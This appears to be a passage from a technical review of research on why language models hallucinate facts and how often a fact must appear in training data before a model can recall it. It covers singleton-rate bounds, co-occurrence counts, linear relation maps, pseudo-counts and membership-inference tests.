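The table shows the lower bound on the error rate for a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates. It also shows the upper bound on the error rate of a calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct, which memorises the answers it has seen and guesses evenly among all dates for everyone else. Here *N* counts only birthday examples.

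| Training examples | Sampling term | Floor, before subtracting δ | Ceiling for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no floor on errors. This comes from the loose constants in the proof and is not evidence that a model trained on fewer birthdays makes fewer errors. The corresponding term in the 2024 theorem is only 0.07 at that size.

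The floor also depends on the number of wrong answers. A question that asks only for the month of birth has 11 wrong answers, so the second term grows to 2/11 and leaves at most 0.02 of the singleton rate. For yes-or-no questions, the bound never rules out an error rate of zero.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. In the sample of 100 birthday statements, 40 of the 60 people appear once, which is 67% of the people, but the singleton rate is 40%. If 800 of 1,000 statements gave Einstein's birthday and the other 200 each gave a different person's, 200 of the 201 people would be singletons, but the rate would be 20%. The error rate is weighted the same way, so the floor would apply to a set of questions in which about four in five are about Einstein.

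A singleton rate near zero removes the floor on errors but doesn't guarantee good answers. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, such as catalogues and authors' web pages, and so add little to the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

Other errors don't depend on how rarely a fact appears in training. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

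### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They took film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few records get many copies and most get few. They varied the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape. They then drew 10,000 records to train a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before it. The trained model generated 10,000 new records.

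As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. The slope varied with the type of model and the data, so Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

Some of a bigram model's errors, however, come from mixing up facts it has seen. If two films share a director, it can start with one film's record and finish with the other's. Models that use more of the preceding text memorise more and hallucinate less.

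In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, without changing the original sample. The benefit disappeared when every example got the same extra weight, because the proportions stayed the same.

They then trained T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on invented biographies that each gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. When the singleton rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by roughly 40%.

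The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, benefited much less. Repetition early in training reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%, and late repetition increased them. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models.

Even the 40% cut is weaker evidence of better knowledge than it sounds. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the model wrote without being given a name. Repeating some biographies in training makes the model more likely to write about those people, and it gets them right. When the researchers instead gave T5-Small a name and had it fill in a missing detail, repetition lowered its error rate slightly before the rate levelled off, while ordinary training kept lowering it. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become more likely to bring up the repeated facts, which does little for a user who asks about someone else.

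### New statements, false and true

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't escape the theorem just by giving up calibration. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, every hallucination must be such a statement. They also prove that, under sparsity and equal chances of truth, a model that produces anything new almost certainly gives some probability to falsehoods.

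They also bound the amount. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true claims and |*U*| the number of unseen claims. With probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\gamma\,|U|}\right).$$

In the example of 1,000 people and 364,940 unseen claims, this means that, with 95% confidence, at least about 94% of a model's new birthday claims are false. A model can concentrate its guesses on a few dates or spread them over many, but it has no information that would make either approach more accurate. This holds for a training set of any size. In the version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem that assumes only equal chances of truth, the error term grows with the training set, so it seemed that a model with enough training data might avoid the floor on errors.

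The experiments add little support. Das and Srivastava trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. They found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But they counted a text as a hallucination if a human or AI judge thought it could not be a review, which tests coherence more than truth.

The theory also assumes that all new statements are equally likely to be true. This is plausible for birthdays, but it rules out anything that a model could work out. Current models constantly write true sentences that no one has written before, including sums, summaries and deductions.

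Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop that assumption for part of the unseen claims. They suppose there is a frontier of promising claims, each with a chance of being true between α and β, and a much larger mass of arbitrary claims around it. A discovery is a true claim from the frontier. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.25, a model that draws on the frontier should make between one discovery for every nine false frontier claims and one for every three.

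The singleton rate then limits discoveries too. Let ρ be the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. For a calibrated model, and leaving out the small sampling terms, the expected rate of discovery lies between

$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{sr} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta\,\mathrm{sr} .$$

With a singleton rate of 0.40 and ρ of 0.5, that is between 2% and 10% of everything the model produces. In practice α and β are hard to estimate, so the formula is more useful for explaining the direction of the effect than for predicting its size.

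Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training data came from a November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In a separate task, the models had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. On both tasks, both models made more discoveries as the researchers raised the singleton rate of the training set from 0 to 100%. The researchers also tracked errors on unseen materials from the 2024 database, where gpt-oss-20b produced more hallucinations as well as more discoveries as the rate rose.

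When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the same materials data three or five times over, its calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and the trend in discoveries disappeared, as the theory predicts.

The singletons in these experiments differed slightly from facts stated once. For materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted an example as a singleton if no other example contained the same set of chemical elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide are different substances, but they would count as a repetition because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen. A high singleton rate could therefore simply mean that the training set covered more of chemistry. To check this, the researchers fixed the number of element sets at 5,000 in 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the singleton rate. Variety alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though raising the rate in this design also concentrates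 the other examples in fewer sets.

The same singleton rate therefore predicts almost only falsehoods for birthdays, but a mixture of true and false statements in a field with patterns to learn.

### Escaping the floor

The theorem applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text, including how often "I don't know" appears. Adding such replies to the text therefore has limited benefit. If half of all replies about birthdays were "I don't know", regardless of the person, a calibrated model would abstain on half the questions about people it had never seen and guess on the rest, and it would also abstain on half the questions about people whose birthdays it had memorised.

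A model that abstains only when it lacks the answer can avoid all errors. Suppose the source always gives a date, the missing mass is 0.20, and the model answers correctly for everyone it has seen and says "I don't know" for everyone else. All of the model's replies are above the probability cutoff, but only 80% of the source's replies are, so δ is 0.20 and the floor disappears. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says it doesn't know.

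In a later article, Kalai and colleagues conclude that models after alignment training should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means how well a model's probabilities match the source text. The model that abstains for unseen people departs from that text to avoid making up facts, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still match how often they are right.

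Such a model has to distinguish the people it has seen from those it has not, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it can. The constructed model in the table gives one date a probability of 1 for a person it has seen, and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for a person it has not. Anyone who could read those probabilities would know which answers to trust, even though the model errs at about the singleton rate. But a model that gave every date a probability of 1/365 for everyone, including Einstein, would also have a δ of zero, and its probabilities wouldn't show which people it had seen.

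## How often a fact must appear before a model can recall it

The model Kalai and colleagues constructed remembers every birthday it has seen even once. Real models usually need many more repetitions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions when roughly 10 training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did.

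### Counting facts in a corpus

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often the training text states a fact, such as that Dante was born in Florence, by counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. They also linked the entities in each test question and its accepted answers, then counted the documents that contained both the question entity and the answer entity. When a question named several entities, they used the one that occurred most often with the answer, which tends to raise the count. They dropped questions with a count of zero because the linker had probably missed something, so their results start at one document.

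A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If a third is typical, a count of 1,000 means that roughly 330 documents state the fact.

Searching for names as plain text is simpler, but "Buffalo" can mean a city, its football team or an animal, and a passage may call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared ways of finding every passage in Wikipedia about a given entity. When they searched for its main name only, up to 16% of the passages were about something else. When they added all its aliases and ignored capital letters, the share of correct passages fell as low as 27%. Their method combines Wikipedia's links, an entity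 linker and a program that works out what words like "he" or "the team" refer to. At least 97% of the passages it found were correct. But the links helped most, and ordinary web text doesn't have links that reliable.

Searches for an exact sentence can undercount instead. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a curly quotation mark or a different line break is enough to hide a copy, so the count is only a minimum. A count of zero can mean either that the fact never appeared or that the search tool is broken. To check the tool, the researchers start every batch of searches with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which they know are in the corpus.

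For each question, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched 97 million web documents, took the 100 best results, kept those that contained the answer, and used a language model to check whether the surrounding text really answered the question. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this check cut the share of questions counted as having an answer in the corpus from 73.9% to 66.2%. A model with 1.9 billion weights, trained on the same documents, correctly answered about 20% of the questions that passed the check and only 0.8% of the rest, so the search seems to have missed few facts that the model had learned. The method's main limitation is that no count can exceed 100.

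### From correlation to cause

In every model that Kandpal and colleagues tested, accuracy rose with the co-occurrence count. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, and so did models given the relevant paragraph in the prompt, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder.

The number of documents that mention just the subject or just the answer also predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that the fame of the subject or the answer isn't all that matters.

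To test whether seeing a fact more often causes better recall, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and only a little on those that had lost few, which the first model had rarely answered correctly anyway. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model was slightly worse overall because it trained for fewer steps, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the missing facts.

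Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made much smaller changes. They used OLMo 2, an open model with publicly released training data and saved versions from many points in training. They picked facts that the model first got right at a certain point, went back to the previous saved version, and repeated the training in between, replacing the documents that mentioned both entities in a fact. They replaced at most 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. Earlier documents may already have taught the model part of each fact.

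When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity, a much cruder change that affected 17–44% of the documents, the learning disappeared. In the reverse experiment, they moved documents with both entities to an earlier point in training, and the model learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner. Co-occurrence is therefore a cause of recall, but not the only one.

### Popularity as a substitute

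Mallen, Asai and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), used the popularity of entities on Wikipedia instead of counts from training data. Their test, PopQA, includes questions about both famous and obscure entities. Kandpal and colleagues note that Mallen's group, working independently, also found that accuracy closely followed frequency.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and compared how well page views and actual counts from the training text predicted its accuracy. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of the page views of either. This makes sense because a singer's page views are the same whether the question is about her birthplace or the name of her primary school.

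Counts from a different corpus may be a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their counts in five corpora, and the rankings from any two corpora had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large corpus is usually rare in the others too.

### Results from open training data

Gu and colleagues grouped their questions by number of supporting documents (1–5, 6–20, 21–50, and at least 51). They tested nanochat, a family of small open models. The versions with 1.9 and 2.2 billion weights correctly answered 22–28% of the Natural Questions that had supporting documents, and accuracy more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest.

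Versions with 561 million weights showed no such rise. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models are too small to memorise facts. But the models answered only about 2% of the questions even when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they may simply have been unable to answer questions.

Other small models do learn frequent facts. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of four designs, with 172 to 432 million weights, on Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that name both entities of each fact. To test a fact, they compared several complete sentences, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with other cities, and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The models got 26–33% right for facts with fewer than 1,024 sentences, and 79–89% for facts with at least 1,024.

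Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion weights, which had to produce the answer themselves. The models scored 66% on PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% overall, because most PopQA questions are about rare facts. OLMo 2 1B, which learned from far more text, scored 74% on the questions about frequent pairs and 13.9% overall.

The two studies disagree about which facts a larger model handles better. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, model size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and made little difference below that. Christoph and colleagues found that size helped mainly with the rarer facts. The difference may come from the tests, since a model that has learned a fact only weakly can sometimes pick the right sentence from a list but not produce the answer unaided.

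### How a memory builds up and fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier open model, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the next stretch of training. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. After every step, they measured the log probability, ℓ, that the model gave to the right words in a test sentence.

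Each appearance raised this probability within a few steps, and it then fell again as training moved on to other text. The share of the gain that remains *t* steps after the peak is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}} .$$

If ℓ rises from −8 to −6 and later drops to −7, the model has kept half of its gain. At *R* = 0, ℓ is back at −8. Repetitions add up only if the next one comes before the last gain has disappeared. Ten mentions spread over a long training run may therefore leave almost no gain, while ten close together might be enough for the model to recall the fact, at least for a while.

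The version with 7 billion weights gained more from each appearance of a fact than the version with 1 billion. Versions from later in training gained no more than earlier ones, so training on more text did not make a model learn facts faster.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes further disadvantages for rare facts. Training on common material can overwrite the few adjustments a rare fact produces. Rare names also tend to break into many tokens, which makes them harder to learn as units.

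Experiments with invented facts avoid the errors of counting in natural text because the researchers decide how often each fact appears. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights improved quickly on multiple-choice questions until they had seen a fact about 300 times, and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies of natural text report slower learning, perhaps because they count documents that never state the fact.

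Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much information models can store. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. The birth dates in these biographies have 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits, which is the capacity of roughly 8 weights after 1,000 exposures or 16 after 100. These figures are limits on the total a model can hold, so a large model with few facts to learn may need fewer exposures.

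How well a model recalls a fact also depends on the rest of its training text. When the researchers mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. When they put a special marker at the start of each biography, the drop for facts seen 100 times shrank to a factor of 2. The name of a reliable website might have the same effect in real text, so a hundred mentions on Wikipedia could help a model recall a fact more than a hundred on sites full of junk.

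### Stored but hard to retrieve

A model may also memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, found that this happens when each biography in the training data appears in only one wording, and that later training on questions does not fix it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), another paper in the series, reports one such experiment, in which models answered 96.6% of questions correctly when pretraining had included five differently worded versions of each biography, with the sentences shuffled, and 9.7% when it had included only one. Mixing questions about some of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on questions about the others to more than 85%, even with a single version of each biography.

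Copies of a web page therefore raise the count of a fact but do little to help a model recall it. Chang and colleagues found a smaller difference between identical and reworded passages. Identical passages gave larger gains, but those gains faded faster, and both kinds ended up at a similar level. However, the researchers measured the probability of words in a sentence, which is an easier test than answering a question.

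Large models seem to store many rare facts that they cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before it answered raised its recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least viewed Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most viewed. Across the models designed for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts that it had apparently not stored. Each question needs only one fact, so reasoning probably helps the model find the answer rather than work it out.

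Smaller models store fewer rare facts, so a low count in training is more likely to mean that the model has nothing to recall. The gap in storage between popular and rare facts was much wider for Gemma 3 4B than for the largest models.

### Where the count misleads

Counting how often a fact appears ignores the direction of the question, which matters for facts like Oasis's first gig. Calderon and colleagues found that models no longer struggle with reversed questions when they can choose from a list of answers. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reversed questions than on direct ones. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. The link between band and club seems to be in the weights, though it is easier to recall in one direction than the other.

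Some answers are easy to guess without having seen the fact. For example, the test that Nadkarni and colleagues used includes the fact that Microsoft makes Microsoft Windows, which a model can guess from the product's name. A model can also guess the most common answer to a type of question. Correct guesses make it look as if the model needs very few exposures to recall a fact, or none.

Other answers follow from facts the model knows. A model that knows the areas of France and Brazil can say which is larger even if no document compares them. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked how small models learn to do this when trained on ordinary text with some added comparisons. Early in training, the models picked the country they had seen more often. Later they picked whichever came first, or whichever came last,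 in the question. With enough added examples, they finally chose by area.

The small models had seen the test comparisons in training, so they may have memorised some of the answers. But OLMo 2 went through the same phases in the same order without any added comparisons in its training data. Some phases did not appear for some tasks and model sizes.

Picking the country mentioned more often is a useful shortcut, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. It fails for France and Brazil, since Brazil is larger but the training text mentions France about three times as often. The small models never lost this bias completely, and even late in training they did better when the right answer was the more frequent country. Here a high count made the models more likely to choose a country, whether or not it was correct.

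The number of exposures needed also depends on the model. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. On questions with fewer than 100, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a steady amount each time the number of weights grew tenfold. At that rate, a BLOOM model that differed only in size would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights to match people. Recent models do far better on obscure facts than this forecast would suggest, although researchers have mostly tested them on different questions.

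### How sharp the boundary is

Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to the chance that a model gets a fact right after *x* matching sentences in training:

$$P(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher α means the model learns more from each sentence. The table applies the formula to the models with the lowest and highest α.

| Sentences with both entities | GPT-2 design, 209 million weights (α = 0.084) | Llama design, 360 million weights (α = 0.120) |
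|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The 12% at zero includes facts whose statements the search missed, as well as lucky guesses from the list of answers. The curve rises gradually, with no threshold at which a fact becomes known. For the most frequent facts, though, the curve is too low, and accuracy climbs more steeply than the formula predicts. The Llama-style model got 85.4% right for facts that appeared in at least 1,024 sentences.

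If this model answered only questions about facts above that threshold, its accuracy would rise from 34.4% to 85.4%. But the three accuracies that Christoph and colleagues report imply that only about 3% of the facts in the test are that frequent, so the model would withhold about 92% of its correct answers. A lower threshold would keep more of them but add many more errors.

A model can also gain and lose facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps. It sometimes learned facts it had seen only 1–10 times in that interval, and sometimes forgot facts it had seen more than 1,000 times.

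Even a complete record of the training text may not be enough to tell whether a model can recall a fact near the boundary. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training several times, with the same starting weights and the same documents in the same order, and got different results. They attribute the differences to tiny variations that arise when many processors share the work.

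## What trace of frequency remains in a trained model

Few developers publish their training data, so most people can't look up how often a fact appeared in it. They could still estimate the count if training left a readable trace of it in the weights. Each appearance of a fact in training tends to raise the probability that the model gives to it, so that probability is the obvious place to look.

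### Why probability is a poor count

A probability is a share, so very different counts can produce the same probability. The model that Kalai and colleagues constructed gives the same probability to a birthday mentioned once, in an obituary, as to Einstein's, because one mention out of one is the same share as 10,000 out of 10,000.

Probability also depends on how predictable the words are. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that after passages were deleted from a training set, a model trained on the rest could still complete some of them word for word.

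*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* measures how much of a sentence's probability comes from exposure, using sentences from classic novels and exact counts of their copies in public training data. One test replaced a single word in a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "rather a week" for Jane Austen's "quite a week", and checked that the new sentence appeared nowhere in the corpus. In more than 90% of pairs, OLMo 2 models gave the original a higher probability, by a factor of about 1.5 per token. The gap was about the same, within the noise, for originals with one copy and originals with hundreds, so it probably reflects how well the original word fits rather than memory of the sentence.

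Another test kept the wording fixed by running the same 747 sentences through pairs of models. Each pair had an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model, whose training sets contained different numbers of copies of each sentence. If exposure leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it better than the other model. Within each book, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss (the average negative log probability per token) was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Copy counts therefore explained less than 1% of the variation.

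### Linear maps inside the model

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of training frequency inside the network instead of in its output. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. When a model continues "John Lennon is a lead singer of" with "The Beatles", many layers of complicated computation lie between the hidden state for Lennon and the one that produces the answer.

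For some relations, a single simple formula closely approximates all those layers:

$$o \approx W s + b .$$

Here *s* is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and *o* is the final hidden state, from which the model chooses the next token. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every singer, so only *s* changes between questions. To find *W*, the researchers took eight examples of a relation, measured how small changes in *s* affected *o* in each, and averaged the results. They chose *b* so that the formula fitted the examples.

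To test a map, they used it to calculate edits to a subject's hidden state meant to make the model give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The map's causality score is the share of these edits that work.

Merullo and colleagues fitted maps for 25 relations in two OLMo models and in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. The researchers could also test saved versions of the OLMo models, where it made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold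 early or late in training.

These thresholds apply to averages over whole relations, so a relation above the threshold can include many rare facts. A model can also know facts without having a linear map for them. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included examples, although the causality score was 44% and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which introduced this way of fitting the maps, reports that GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time.

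A later study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link to frequency. It fitted maps for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and measured how often a map's top answer matched the model's own. This match rate had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.14 with the frequency of the subject alone. The two studies scored the maps and counted names differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

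Rohweder and colleagues found that how strongly the subject alone evokes the answer was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74. They gave the model only a name followed by "is known for" and estimated from its hidden state which words it was likely to produce. A country's name readily evokes its capital, but a person's name seldom evokes their mother, and the map for mothers matched the model only 7% of the time. Frequent mentions of a pair may well strengthen such associations, but a fact can be common in the training text without being what its subject is known for.

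### Estimating counts from the maps

If frequent relations have better maps, the quality of a map should help predict frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict frequency. Its inputs were how well the map worked for an example, the log probability the language model gave to the right answer, and how often the language model answered correctly. They tested the forest on relations left out of its training data, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

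About 70% of predictions were correct for how often the object alone, such as The Beatles, appeared. The predictions were barely better than guessing the average when the only inputs were the log probability and the model's accuracy. Predictions of how often the subject and object appeared together were hardly better than that guess, even with the full set of inputs.

The researchers then trained the predictor on one model and tested it on another, whose training data the predictor had not used. The table shows the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true value.

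| Inputs | Object, tested on GPT-J | Object, tested on OLMo 7B | Pair, tested on GPT-J | Pair, tested on OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the map | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guess the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The percentages for pairs are higher only because the true counts are close together, so the average is a good guess. On OLMo 7B, the map did one percentage point better than guessing the average.

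Some predictions were close. The method estimated that Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, appeared 59 times in GPT-J's training data, and the true count was 48. But for Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, so the method was partly measuring something about her sons.

Estimating whether a model knows a fact requires a count of how often the two entities in it appeared together in training. Florence's overall frequency is the same whether the question is about Dante or an obscure clerk born there, so it can't show which of their birthplaces the model has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that the size of a subject's hidden state also reflects its popularity, but that too describes one entity rather than a pair.

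Even if predictions were reliably within a factor of ten, a prediction of 1,000 could mean anything from 100 to 10,000. The formula that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their Llama-style model would then put the chance of a correct answer anywhere from 49% to 71%. The method also needs the right answer as an input, so a model could not use it to decide whether to trust its own answer.

Ambiguous names are another source of error. When Rohweder and colleagues examined the hidden state for the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. An estimate for an obscure person may partly reflect a more famous person with the same surname.

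### Pseudo-counts

How much a model's probability for an item changes after one more example might show how often the model has seen that item, even when the probability itself does not. An item seen once in a sample of two and an item seen 1,000 times in a sample of 2,000 both have a probability of 0.5. One more viewing raises the first to 2/3 but the second only to 1,001/2,001.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, turned this into a formula for a pseudo-count. They wanted to reward game-playing programs for reaching situations they had rarely seen. Exact counts were little use because the same screen almost never appears twice, so they trained a model to assign probabilities to screens. Let ρ be an item's probability before one more viewing and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the model behaves like a tally with *N*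 viewings of the item among *n* in total, then

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

The first equation gives *n* = *N*/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(*N*/ρ + 1) = *N* + 1, and solving for *N* gives

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

In the sample of 100 birthday statements, someone who came up four times has ρ = 0.04. One more statement about that person would raise ρ to 5/101, or about 0.0495. The formula gives 0.04 × 0.9505/0.0095, which is 4, without using the sample size.

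Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real count. It also stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which was correct because the chicken reached the far side 1,285 times and was at the start about 140,000 times. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two positions didn't match the ratio between their real counts.

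To apply this to a language model, a researcher could train the finished model on one more statement of a fact and measure how much its probability rises. The main difficulty is that the result depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In a tally, each new entry has less influence than the last, because it is one of a growing number. Suppose instead that every viewing moves the probability a fixed fraction α of the way to 1. The formula then gives

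$$N = \rho\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.01, an item that makes up 4% of the data has a pseudo-count of about 4, whether it has appeared four times or 40,000 times. Ranking facts by pseudo-count would therefore give the same order as ranking them by raw probability. Bellemare and colleagues show that pseudo-counts match real counts only if the model's updates shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) likewise requires the learning rate to fall over time. Anyone who runs the test on a finished language model has to choose the learning rate, which partly determines the result.

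Real networks don't move every probability by the same fraction, so the rise might still contain some information about frequency, but it would be hard to measure. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a new fact peaks within a few steps and then fades, so the pseudo-count would depend on when the researcher measured ρ′. If the probability doesn't rise at all, the formula gives an infinite count, as if the model had seen the fact infinitely often, when it had actually failed to learn it. If the probability falls, the count is negative. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of exploration methods, lists the assumption that probability always rises among the reasons pseudo-counts are hard to use even in games.

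By design, seeing one item also raises the pseudo-counts of similar items. This helps in *Freeway*, because crossing the road is the same event wherever the cars are. With facts, it could make an obscure person look familiar because the model was trained on many similar biographies.

### Whether a text was in the training data at all

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in the training data, which is easier than counting how often it appeared. The simplest method compares the model's loss on the text with its loss on texts it never saw. If this comparison can't show whether a text was in the training data, the model's loss is unlikely to show how often it appeared.

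Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, knew the correct answers for certain because they trained their own models and randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert. The table shows the simple loss test's AUROC for ranking inserted texts above ones left out. These results are for their largest model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Passages from obscure books | Invented biographies | Exam questions (MMLU) |
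|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is almost undetectable, and the best of the four methods Wei and colleagues tried reached only 0.58. By 64 copies the test is already perfect, so its score can't distinguish 64 copies from 256. The loss therefore contains information about frequency, but mostly between a few copies and a few dozen.

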